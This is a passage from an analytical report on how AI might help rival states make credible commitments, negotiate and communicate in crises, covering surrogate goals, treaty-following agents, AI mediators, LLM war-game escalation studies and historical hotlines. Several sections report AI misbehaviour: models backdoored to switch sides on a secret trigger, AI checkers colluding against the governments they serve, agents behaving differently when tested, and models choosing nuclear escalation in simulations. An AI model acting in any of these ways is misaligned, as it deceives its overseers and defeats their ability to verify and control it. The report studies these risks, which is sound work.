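Under the agreement, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and both reveal their choices at once. They have already committed to carrying out the real actions and payments that the result requires. If only the first player wrote "dare", the second concedes and receives a payment of 3, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both wrote "dare", they draw lots, with a 5/12 chance of a real collision and a 7/12 chance that both swerve. Each player's average payoff in that case is −2.

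Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives do not change. In both versions, daring is the better choice only if the other player has less than a one-in-six chance of daring. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that people would play the new game as they would have played the old one. If so, neither player can end up worse off, and they don't have to agree on who would have backed down.

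This is a clever way around disagreement, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem, because the players must already be able to bind themselves to the payments, the lottery and the concession. Two states that could do so would already have solved much of the problem.

The surrogate goal is the version closest to working software. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a company unless the company leaves a market. The company could instruct its AI agent to take a threat to burn the $100 instead just as seriously. Threatening to burn the money would then be just as likely to work, and the company would not be harmed if the rival carried out the threat.

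In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build this behaviour into language models and tested them on 101 scenarios. Explaining the goal to the model worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked much better, and so did a procedure that detects a substitute threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and asks the model to respond to the translation in a fresh context. That procedure also had the fewest side effects. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model, so newer models might follow plain instructions better.

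The method also requires the party making the threat to believe that the agent cares equally about both outcomes. A company may be able to show this for software. But a government probably wouldn't react to a rival burning its own money as it would to a missile strike, and the rival is even less likely to believe that it would.

### Two devices for states

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents that follow orders unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. If the treaty banned cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, an agent ordered to disable a rival's power grid would check the order against the treaty's text and refuse.

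The proposal is meant to address three weaknesses of ordinary treaties on AI. Checking how a state uses its agents could expose its secrets. A state that promises to share the benefits of AI may later stop sharing them. Agents may also find loopholes that the treaty's drafters missed. If a state's agents were unable to help it break the treaty, inspectors might be able to examine how the agents work without watching everything they do.

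AI companies already train models to follow written principles, which is some precedent for training agents to follow treaties, but *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour. A treaty-following agent would also have to interpret vague language. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the agent could apply the interpretation rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or that a treaty could include its own rules and a tribunal. It also argues that the law should treat an agent's acts as acts of the state that deployed it, so that a government could not escape responsibility by blaming its software.

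The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, not those of private companies. This is a large gap because private companies build the most capable systems in the United States.

Treaty-following agents could not make a promise unbreakable. Suppose A has grown stronger and its leaders order their agents to take B's share. If the agents refuse, the leaders can still retrain them, replace them or give the job to people. The refusal gives B time and perhaps a warning, but these help only if B can still respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) similarly argues that a pause in AI development depends on each country being able to act in time if the other secretly advances.

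A more ambitious idea is for two rival governments to let an AI system built jointly by their own AI systems make decisions for them. Each government's system would first verify that the new one had no hidden loyalty to the other side. Allan Dafoe, the lead author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and now at Google DeepMind, described the idea in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He credits it to Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the precipice*. Dafoe considers it the most compelling account of how AI could solve commitment problems, but warns against counting on it.

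In a separate interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman explained why such verification is difficult today. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it encounters a signal that would never occur by chance, and then to switch sides. Governments already face a milder form of this problem with ordinary software. Russian or Chinese security agencies can search Microsoft Windows for hidden ways in, but they can't be sure of finding them all. Access to the full source code and development history would help, because a cheater would have more chances to make a mistake, but people have planted flaws even in software whose code is public.

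Shulman expects the problem to become fairly easy once the technology matures, because each country could then train its own trusted systems. The dangerous period comes earlier, when one country is ahead. The leader may refuse to hand over its model because the model is its main source of bargaining power, and the laggard may be unable to evaluate it anyway. Shulman suggests that the laggard could use its weaker models to cross-examine the leader's stronger ones, since checking an argument can be easier than coming up with it. Rules such as announcing predictions before running an experiment would make it harder for the stronger model to lie. Shulman thinks this could settle some critical questions, though less well than a model that both sides trust.

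The two AI systems building the third might also collude against both governments. Duclaux and colleagues study program games largely because of this danger. Many safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another, and the transparency that lets them cooperate could also help them collude. Dafoe thinks collusion is probably one of the biggest drawbacks of cooperative AI.

### What makes a promise credible?

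Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, sorts the ways in which advanced AI systems might make believable promises to one another.

| Approach | Why a rival might believe the promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | The rival can see how the system makes decisions | Modern AI systems are largely opaque |
| Central arbitrator | A far more capable system vouches for the promise | The arbitrator is expensive and must stay far ahead of those it judges |
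| Trust network | An intermediary that both sides trust vouches for it | Trust depends on accidents of history and design |
| Automatic mechanism | A simple device acts without any further decision | It can't handle complicated deals or unexpected events |
| Delegation | An agent with suitable incentives carries it out | The rival has to verify those incentives |
| Repetition and punishment | Cheating would spoil future dealings or bring a penalty | A party may behave well until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile |

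Leskelä looks for an approach that can handle many kinds of promise, does not depend on one particular AI design, and costs less than the cooperation is worth. None of the six approaches clearly meets all three requirements.

The proposals for states are weak on some of the same requirements. Treaty-following agents, a form of delegation, could handle almost any promise because a treaty can contain almost anything, but a rival would still have to inspect how they work. The jointly built AI would be a central arbitrator. Leskelä argues that several parties of similar capability could supervise its construction closely enough to stop any one of them from secretly biasing it, but the parties in an AI race may not be similar enough in capability.

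Automatic mechanisms are closest to what states have already used. Leskelä's example is the Soviet system presumably built to retaliate for a nuclear attack using sensor readings, with very little human involvement. Such a device is easy to understand, but a flaw in its design or sensors could be disastrous. Leskelä notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have brought nuclear forces close to launching by mistake.

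This classification is also relevant to the fear that better commitment devices would strengthen threats. Leskelä expects promises to cooperate to be easier to make credible than threats, except where a simple automatic device is enough, because checking a complicated commitment takes work from both sides. A state that expects to gain from a deal will do that work, but the target of a threat has every reason not to. If Leskelä is right, researchers who want to reduce conflict should prefer devices that the other side must help to verify.

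*Demonstrating Restraint* warns that if the United States could make believable promises about how it would use AI, its adversaries might try to coerce it into making more of them. A government that cannot bind itself can refuse such demands by pointing out that its promise would be worthless.

### From software to governments

In Duclaux and colleagues' theory, programs could include company bylaws and government constitutions. But the theory leaves out a government's ability to amend, reinterpret or ignore its constitution. A rival that has read every word of it may still not know which the government will do.

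One of their theorems shows how much this matters. Suppose each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees. Then, if neither player randomises, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, so both states still arm in the arms-spending game.

A state that has promised to use treaty-following agents could go back on that promise by replacing them after an inspection or by keeping others that it never declared. It could also repeal the law that requires the agents to obey the treaty, though a rival would probably notice this if the state publishes its laws. Monitoring chips and data centres might limit the number of undeclared agents.

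A hidden flaw is worse, because the state would not need to replace anything. Dafoe points out that a very subtle flaw could change the meaning of everything an inspector reads from a model's internal workings. Testing the model's behaviour may not reveal the flaw either. Duclaux and colleagues observe that if a rival sees only an agent's responses to tests, the agent can behave differently everywhere else. Testing therefore deters cheating only if the agent cannot tell a test from real use.

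But the theorem describes an extreme case in which cheating is always invisible. Suppose that a state secretly replaces its restrained agent with one that arms, and that its rival has some chance of finding out in time to arm as well. The cheating state loses 2 if its rival finds out and nothing if it doesn't, whereas it would lose 1 by honest restraint. On average, cheating is worse than restraint once the chance of discovery exceeds one half. In experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues also found that cooperation increased as programs learned more about each other.

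In general, a deal needs only enough verification to make it better for each side than the alternative. In the bargaining example, B can get 30 by fighting now. Suppose A offers B a lasting share of 40, backed by a device that might fail. If it fails, A will take everything. B should accept if the device has at least a 75 per cent chance of working. The most A would be willing to offer is 55, and B should accept that if the chance is at least about 55 per cent. If war would be so destructive that B could get only 10 by fighting, a 25 per cent chance would be enough for B to accept 40.

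This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a device because it is imperfect. It also suggests that money or territory can make up for weak verification. But it doesn't give B a way to estimate the chance that the device will work. Engineers can estimate how often a part fails from past failures, but a rival that plants a flaw in its model means it to escape notice. If B searches and finds nothing, either the model is clean or the rival hid the flaw well. A cautious government might assume there is a hidden flaw and attack even though the device would have worked.

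### When both sides bind themselves too soon

Better commitment devices could cause some of the conflicts they are meant to prevent. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a disputed resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before discovering that the demands are incompatible, and then neither can back down.

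Conditional demands are an obvious remedy, but both parties may still prefer unconditional ones. If one party insists on 60 per cent only when the other has not locked in an incompatible demand, a rival that knows this can demand more and wait for the first party to give way.

Safe Pareto improvements are another approach. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that can renegotiate. Each program keeps its original demand, but if the demands clash and both programs can renegotiate, they propose outcomes that would be better for everyone than the conflict. If their proposals match, they carry them out. In an example from the Center, one party demands 50 per cent and the other 80, and the second would respond to a clash by setting off a doomsday device. If they renegotiate, they fight for control without the device, which is still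 bad but much less destructive.

Under the paper's assumptions, no party ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand, so if both demand 60 per cent, each would get the equivalent of at least 40 per cent. The paper cites nuclear proliferation and military disputes as bargaining problems that make such work important, but its guarantee applies to programs that can inspect each other.

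Making conflict less harmful may also encourage parties to risk it. In the game of Chicken above, suppose the agreement had improved only the collision payoff, from −9 to −2. Daring would then be the better choice whenever the other player's chance of daring was below 40 per cent, compared with one in six before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's agreement avoids this by improving the payoffs from swerving as well. The Center expects parties to join a safe Pareto improvement only if joining does not encourage the other side to demand more, and it considers how to ensure this an open question.

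The Center suggests that surrogate goals may work only if a party adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. A party that chose its demands first would have chosen them knowing that the substitute threats could not hurt it. For two governments, this would mean agreeing on how to handle clashing demands before either announces one, which takes negotiation whatever software they use afterwards.

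## Can AI negotiators and mediators help rival governments settle disputes?

AI could help two governments find a deal in three roles, before they commit to it. An adviser works for one government, for example by predicting how the rival will react to an offer. A confidential intermediary receives secret information from both governments and reports only whether there is a deal and, if so, what it is. A neutral drafter uses the positions each side is willing to state openly to look for wording that both can accept.

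A government can consult an adviser without its rival's consent, and it can reject a bad draft. Governments have to trust an intermediary far more, because it holds secrets that could lose them a war if they leaked. But the intermediary is the only one of the three that deals directly with private information, which is one of the main causes of war in the bargaining model.

### Two delegates in a sealed room

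Dafoe described such an intermediary in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Each side puts an AI delegate into a sealed computer system, where the two delegates bargain. The system outputs only a proposed deal or a message that there is none.

In the earlier example, B underestimates A and offers it less than it could get by fighting. A has no easy and safe way to correct the mistake. It could turn down offers for months to show that it can afford to wait, or it could mobilise troops, which is expensive and might start the war. These are costly signals, actions that persuade because a weak state would not find them worth taking.

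In the sealed system, A's delegate could show B's delegate the evidence. B's delegate would work out that B can expect 30 from a war instead of 60, and the two might agree on 57 for A. The governments would see that number, and the operators would then delete both delegates. B's leaders could infer that A is stronger than they thought, but they wouldn't learn why, or where A is vulnerable.

Some information would still leak. If proposals were not binding, B could send in a series of delegates with different limits and note where the answer changed from "deal" to "no deal". Seven well-chosen attempts would locate A's minimum to within one point on a 100-point scale. The governments would have to limit the number of attempts or agree in advance to accept the result.

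Each side would also have to trust the seal, the evidence and its own delegate. A could supply forged documents, although B's delegate could check them against B's secret intelligence without revealing B's sources to A's government. A more capable delegate might talk a weaker one into a bad deal, and nobody could find out how once the operators had deleted both. The delegates could also have the hidden flaws discussed in the previous section.

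Dafoe adds that AI delegates might understand each other less well than diplomats do. People share a biology and much of their culture, and democracies can read each other's newspapers. An AI system could have goals that few people have, such as a willingness to bet everything on a coin toss. But his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that governments could test a model on many past disputes and then use exactly the same model for a new one, which they can't do with a human mediator.

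### The price of honesty

A delegate can prove how many missiles its government has, but can't easily prove the smallest share its leaders would accept, because that depends on how they would choose under pressure. An intermediary therefore has to rely partly on what each side claims.

Suppose a mediator asks each state how much it needs to keep the peace, then splits the rest equally between them. If both answer honestly, A says 45 and B says 30.

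| A claims to need | B claims to need | A ends up with | B ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (true) | 30 (true) | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| 55 | 30 (true) | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| 45 (true) | 50 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 55 | 50 | 45, from war | 30, from war |

Each state gains by exaggerating if the other is honest. If both exaggerate, their claims add up to 105, the mediator reports that there is no deal, and they fight even though a peaceful split would have saved them 25.

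The mediator could discourage exaggeration by sometimes reporting "no deal" when a state claims to need a lot. If a claim of 55 carried at least a 29 per cent chance of "no deal", A would do better to tell the truth if B had answered honestly. But a state that really needed 55 would run the same risk, so some avoidable wars would happen. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that some loss of this kind is generally unavoidable when both sides' minimums are private.

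Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts this limit in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. It aims for a system where lying rarely helps, helps only a little, or helps only in circumstances that are hard to recognise. Each party's AI delegate would read background documents, ask officials what they want, and check with them when important choices came up. The delegates would communicate through a neutral mediator, which a trusted third party would run and which would search for deals all sides would like.

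According to Forethought, AI tools are not yet secure enough for high-stakes negotiations. It also says no one knows how to ensure that an AI delegate reliably serves the deeper interests of the person it represents, since it might learn to please them instead. Forethought expects diplomacy to adopt these tools more slowly than business, and suggests practising on small questions, such as the temperature of an office.

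Early work can be useful even if adoption is slow. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that deliberate effort could bring forward commercially attractive tools by only weeks or months, but tools with weaker commercial backing by many months or even years. A negotiation system for rival governments probably belongs to the second group because it has few paying customers.

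Cryptography could reduce the need to trust whoever runs the mediator. A scheme in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) splits each party's preferences into shares and sends them to two separate computers. The computers can search for an agreement together, but neither can read the preferences alone. If their operators collude, they can recover everything. Two hostile governments might be unusually suitable operators, since neither could read the other's preferences without the other's help. However, the scheme assumes that both computers follow the rules, and a hostile government might tamper with its own.

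An experiment in *Who Should Know What?* (2026) provides some evidence on when an AI mediator helps. Two AI agents traded two kinds of resource in 30 simulated markets where one side had more opportunity to exploit the other. They either negotiated directly or received a proposal from a third copy of the same model, instructed to maximise their total gains. When the mediator had full information about how much each side valued the resources, total gains came close to the maximum possible. When information was scarce or rough, the agents did better by negotiating directly, because they could learn from each other's offers.

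Direct negotiation went worse with full information for all four models in the experiment. The agents' instructions and way of communicating also changed, so information may not explain the whole difference. The result fits the case for a mediator, which can use facts that the parties could exploit if they had them. But rival governments have the strongest reasons to withhold such facts, and a poorly informed mediator was worse than none.

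### Drafting common ground

The best-known AI drafter is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, presented it in *Science* in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
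2. One language model writes a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system holds a simulated election among the drafts.
4. The members rank the leading drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system repeats the process with the criticisms included, and the members choose between the old statement and the new one.

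A round took about 15 minutes. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest majority, but the AI took seconds rather than the minutes human mediators needed. Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues replicated the findings with a representative sample of the British population.

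The simulated election contributed most to the result, but it is the part least applicable to a dispute between two governments. With only two voters, one draft beats another only if both prefer it. The election can remove drafts that are worse for both sides, but it can't choose among the rest, which are the ones the governments are arguing about. It would be more useful at a summit of a hundred states, where the number of positions is itself an obstacle.

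Citizens who discuss the voting age also have little reason to misstate their views, and they give nothing up by endorsing a statement, whereas a government gives something up when it endorses a limit on its computing power. In the *Science* study, the machine gave minority views more than their proportional weight after processing the criticisms. Tessler and colleagues discuss this as a question of fairness, but in a negotiation between states it could also reward whichever government objected most.

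*Habermolt* (2026) goes further. Because people still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops, it proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) comes closer to an international conflict by applying AI to discussions among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. But peacebuilders already want a settlement, and they cannot commit their governments to one.

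### Are language models good advisers?

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on peace negotiations, has tested the advice ordinary chatbots give. *AI on the Frontline* (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025) put scenarios from Syria, Sudan and Mexico to six models: ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. Two teams of five IFIT researchers scored each answer on ten dimensions. All six gave dangerous advice without first making the basic enquiries a human mediator would make.

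The following month, IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025) reported that a few sentences of instruction reduced the main weaknesses. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reported that newer versions did better on a retest, but no model reached the pass mark of 50 points. These scores measure whether answers follow what IFIT's researchers consider good practice. Nobody knows how well they predict whether the advice would help end a war.

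Advice that helps one government may also do nothing for peace. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a contest in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then bargained with one another. Agents with more domineering instructions took a larger share of the value in a deal, but did not reach agreement more often or create more value to share. Two governments could each have good reason to buy a tougher negotiator and be no better off once both had one.

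### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight simulated nations that interacted for 14 turns. On each turn, a model chose for its nation from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations for each of five models in each of three scenarios.

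All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly during the game. But their use of nuclear weapons differed greatly in the scenario with no initial conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them, while nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The figure was 7 per cent for a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

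Instructions can also change how much a model escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran a simpler version of the game with one small model, Mistral-7B. When they told it to think privately about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. Making its choices less random cut the score by 48 per cent. However, a country can avoid escalation by giving in, and they did not measure whether the simulated nations still achieved their aims.

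Newer models do not behave consistently better. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that tested 12 models more recent than those Rivera and colleagues used. The study found similar dangers, which better reasoning did not remove.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and in two other games a random accident built into the rules escalated an extreme move by GPT-5.2 to all-out war.

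In 329 turns, the models sometimes reduced the violence but never made a concession, although the menu included eight, from a minimal gesture to complete surrender. The lack of concessions is the more worrying result for anyone hoping to use such models as negotiators.

Deadlines also changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate was zero without a deadline and 75 per cent with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines had different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause. If time pressure is the main cause, a model that seems restrained in tests without deadlines could be a poor adviser to a state that expects its rival to pull ahead.

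Payne's rules probably encouraged this stubbornness. The crises were contests for territory and standing, and if neither side won outright, the side that was ahead at the end won. A compromise is worth little in such a game, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the models would find a deal that benefited both sides.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested single decisions instead. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, and varied which country was making the decision. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. When the researchers asked a model an identical question about a crisis five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of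 cases.

In some of their questions, the models had to choose whether to cooperate on arms control. GLM-4.7 declined to cooperate in 72 per cent of its answers and Gemini in 69 per cent, while GPT-5.2 cooperated in 56 per cent. But when Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. A negotiator would normally suggest this, but the original questions did not include it as an option.

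The language a model reasons in can also affect its decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models whether to launch a nuclear attack on a defenceless opponent in a scenario presented as a board game. In a version where the attacker was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language. Attacking always guaranteed victory and the prompt didn't mention any harm to people, so these rates are weak evidence of what the models would recommend in a real crisis.

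The tasks in these studies differ too much to show a clear trend from older models to newer ones. GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' questions, but chose it in most of Payne's games and nearly all of Touchent's runs. The rules and wording seem to matter at least as much as the model. A government that wants an AI adviser should test the complete system it plans to use many times, with its own documents and instructions.

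### The record of human mediators

AI mediators should be compared with human ones, whose record is mixed. In *Agreement without Peace?*, Beardsley (2008) found that mediation made the parties to an international crisis more likely to find mutually acceptable terms in the short run, but that crises were more likely to recur in the long run, especially when the mediator had used rewards or pressure. Beardsley suggests that these incentives fade and that mediation can stop the parties from learning how strong each side is.

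Simple success rates are misleading because mediators do not take a random sample of disputes. Suppose there are 100 easy disputes and 100 hard ones. Without help, 70 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones settle, and mediation would raise each rate by ten percentage points. If mediators take on 20 easy disputes and 80 hard ones, 40 per cent of the mediated disputes settle, compared with 60 per cent of the others. Mediation then looks harmful even though it helps with both kinds of dispute.

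The bias can also make mediation look more effective than it is, because governments often accept a mediator only once they are ready to settle. Early trials of AI mediators will probably have this problem, because the first users will be parties that trust the technology and have little at stake. A high success rate among them would be weak evidence of how AI mediators would perform in a confrontation between the United States and China.

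Human mediators also contribute a lot besides information. At Camp David in 1978, American officials repeatedly revised a single draft while Egypt and Israel criticised it, but the United States also offered both countries large amounts of aid and helped to monitor the Sinai peninsula afterwards. Even a fair split needs something to make it last, and although software could have produced the drafts faster, it could not have provided the money or the guarantees.

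If Beardsley is right that outside pressure makes agreements less durable, a mediator with no power of its own might have an advantage. It would probably produce fewer agreements, but they might depend less on a sponsor's continued interest.

### Would a government accept the answer?

The United States and China build most of the leading models, so each would have reason to suspect a mediator from the other of bias. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation, based on United Nations Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia.

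The two governments could test a mediator for bias by giving it the same dispute twice, with their names swapped the second time. Jensen and colleagues did something similar and found that models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. But they caution that some differences may be appropriate, because countries have different policies. In a smaller sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A mediator that ignored such facts in order to treat both sides alike would be badly informed. The governments would also have to repeat the test in both languages. Touchent compared English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, but not Chinese.

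Leaders also have to defend a deal at home. A long, visible negotiation takes time and effort, but it lets a leader show that no better terms were available. A proposal from a sealed computer provides no such evidence, and the secrecy that made it possible also prevents the leader from explaining it. Allies who took no part may suspect that the two powers settled at their expense.

A sound proposal can fail to settle a dispute for years if one government is unable to accept it. Argentina and Chile came close to war in 1978 over islands in the Beagle Channel, then agreed to papal mediation. The pope proposed terms in 1980, which Chile accepted but Argentina's military rulers did not. After those rulers lost the Falklands War and gave up power, an elected government put a settlement to a referendum, and more than four in five voters supported it. The countries signed a treaty in 1984. A faster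 mediator might have shortened the two years before the pope's proposal, but not the four years between the proposal and the treaty.

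## What have hotlines and dialogues done in past crises, and what could they do for AI?

Hotlines and regular talks are easier for governments to agree on than mediation, because they only carry information and neither side has to accept a settlement. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Experience with earlier hotlines suggests that such a channel can clear up some misunderstandings if one side uses it and the other answers.

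### How a hotline is supposed to work

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow in 1958. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed how badly the two governments needed one. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its reports home by commercial telegram, and its diplomats could only hope that the messenger took them straight to the Western Union office. At one point Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, replied to President Kennedy over Radio Moscow because the diplomatic route was too slow.

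The Moscow–Washington hotline opened on 30 August 1963. It was a teletype, which prints written messages, rather than the red telephone of popular image. Officials preferred writing because they thought live translation would cause mistakes and a conversation was more likely to become heated.

A hotline can help manage a crisis before any fighting starts. If a test missile goes off course, for example, the government that launched it knows what happened, but its rival sees only an incoming missile. The first government can use the hotline to explain promptly, and the rival can ask questions and check the explanation against its radar.

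A hotline could also help limit a war. Schelling argued that enemies who cannot talk have to settle on limits both find obvious, such as a river or a ban on nuclear weapons. Talking would let them choose a less obvious limit, such as sparing a particular port. To end the war, they also need to agree on when each side will stop firing and on what terms, and these details are hard to convey through military action alone.

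In the bargaining model, a hotline does little about the main causes of war, because it doesn't make promises or claims of strength more believable. It helps most when neither side wants to fight and one of them is missing a fact.

Nobody knows whether a hotline would still work in a nuclear war. Its terminals are close to likely targets, and in 1965 a Finnish farmer cut the original cable with a plough. Engineers have since added satellites, fax and email, but how well the system would survive an attack is secret. Desmond Ball, an Australian defence scholar, warned in 1991 that the link might fail just before the stage of a war when most deaths would occur.

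Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on their donations, reviewed the evidence on hotlines and made an illustrative estimate of what a sturdier link would be worth. It assumed a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, and a 20 per cent chance that such a war would kill a billion people instead of a million. If a better hotline lowered the 20 per cent to 19.98 per cent, it would save an average of about 2,000 lives a year:

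*0.01 × 0.0002 × 999 million ≈ 2,000*

The calculation shows how much is at stake, but the size of the reduction is an assumption. A hotline that raised the risk of escalation by the same tiny amount would lead to as many deaths as the assumed reduction would prevent.

### The record in past crises

The Six-Day War of June 1967 provides the best evidence, because all the hotline messages between the American and Soviet governments from that crisis are public. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

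Founders Pledge classified 85.7 per cent of the messages as crisis management, 4.8 per cent as threats or escalation, and 9.5 per cent as mixed or unclear. These percentages would fit a total of 21 messages, with only one classed as a threat or escalation. They describe the messages' purpose, not their effect. On 10 June, Kosygin warned of military action if Israel did not stop fighting. Ball thought the exchange that day may have prevented a clash between the superpowers, but Steven Miller, in a 2021 history of nuclear hotlines, thought it intensified the crisis.

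In November 1983, some Soviet officials apparently feared that Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons, was cover for a real attack. Neither side is known to have used the hotline. American leaders did not know how alarmed the Soviet side was, so they had no reason to reassure it. A government that expects a surprise attack also has little reason to ask the suspected attacker about it.

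The hotline may have had a clear success a year later. On 28 December 1984, the Soviet Union reportedly used it to warn the United States that a missile launched by mistake was heading towards Hamburg. The missile crashed in Finland. A hotline is meant for this kind of message, but Ball seems to have taken the story from a British tabloid, and there is little other evidence for it.

The record between the United States and China is worse. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The two presidents already had a direct link, but Chinese leaders did not respond to repeated American attempts to reach them. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, said it was "sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone". China released the crew after 11 days, once the American ambassador had delivered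 a carefully worded letter of regret. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

India and Pakistan also had a hotline in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. India knew the launch was an accident but reportedly did not use the hotline to say so, even though Pakistan was preparing to strike back.

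Governments may stay silent because officials do not yet know what has happened or are waiting for leaders to agree on a position. They may also refuse to talk in order to show anger, since answering the hotline would weaken that signal. Founders Pledge considers it an open question whether Chinese leaders see hotlines as a way to reduce risk or as a source of advantage in a crisis. The answer probably matters more for an AI channel than the choice of equipment does.

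### What would have happened otherwise?

None of these cases shows what would have happened without the hotline, or if a government that stayed silent had used it. If crises were calmer after a hotline opened, the hotline may not be the reason, because better relations can lead to both.

The record is also incomplete. The American and Soviet governments never published a full list of the times they used their hotline. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary for most of the 1980s, called it invaluable in major crises, but outsiders can't check the cases he had in mind. The most useful exchanges may still be secret, but it is equally possible that officials have disclosed the successes and kept the rest secret.

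The spread of hotlines around the world is weak evidence that they work, since a government may want one for prestige or as an easy way to look responsible. Leaders also have other ways to reach each other quickly. President Trump once gave North Korean leader Kim Jong Un a direct telephone number, for much the same reason governments give for building hotlines. But Washington and Moscow kept using their hotline after faster channels became available, perhaps because a message on it shows that the sender considers the matter urgent.

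Newer studies have not settled the question. Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon argued in 2020 that using the hotline encourages leaders to act as though they trust each other. But they seem to have chosen crises where leaders cooperated, so their cases can't show whether the hotline caused the cooperation. A crisis game in which only some groups of players had a direct link could avoid this problem, but Founders Pledge knew of no such experiment when it published its review.

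In the leverage example near the start, we assumed that a crisis line would remove 2 per cent of the harm from the race. We cannot tell from the historical record whether the true figure is a tenth of that or several times as much.

### A routine instead of a telephone

A hotline is for use after something has gone wrong. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union aimed to make incidents between their navies rarer. Their ships and aircraft had often harassed each other during the 1960s, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days.

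The agreement set rules for how captains and pilots should behave when they met. Ships had to stay out of each other's formations, signal their manoeuvres and keep a safe distance when watching the other side. They were not allowed to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at each other, or to shine searchlights at each other's bridges. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review the incidents since the last meeting. They kept meeting in the early 1980s, when relations between the two governments were very bad.

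In a 1985 study, Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success" and found that serious incidents had become less common. Relations had also improved in the early 1970s, so the agreement may not have been the only cause. It could still have helped, because neither navy wanted a collision, each captain could see whether the other was following the rules, and a single breach was too small to give either side a lasting advantage. The agreement also left both countries free to build as many ships as they liked.

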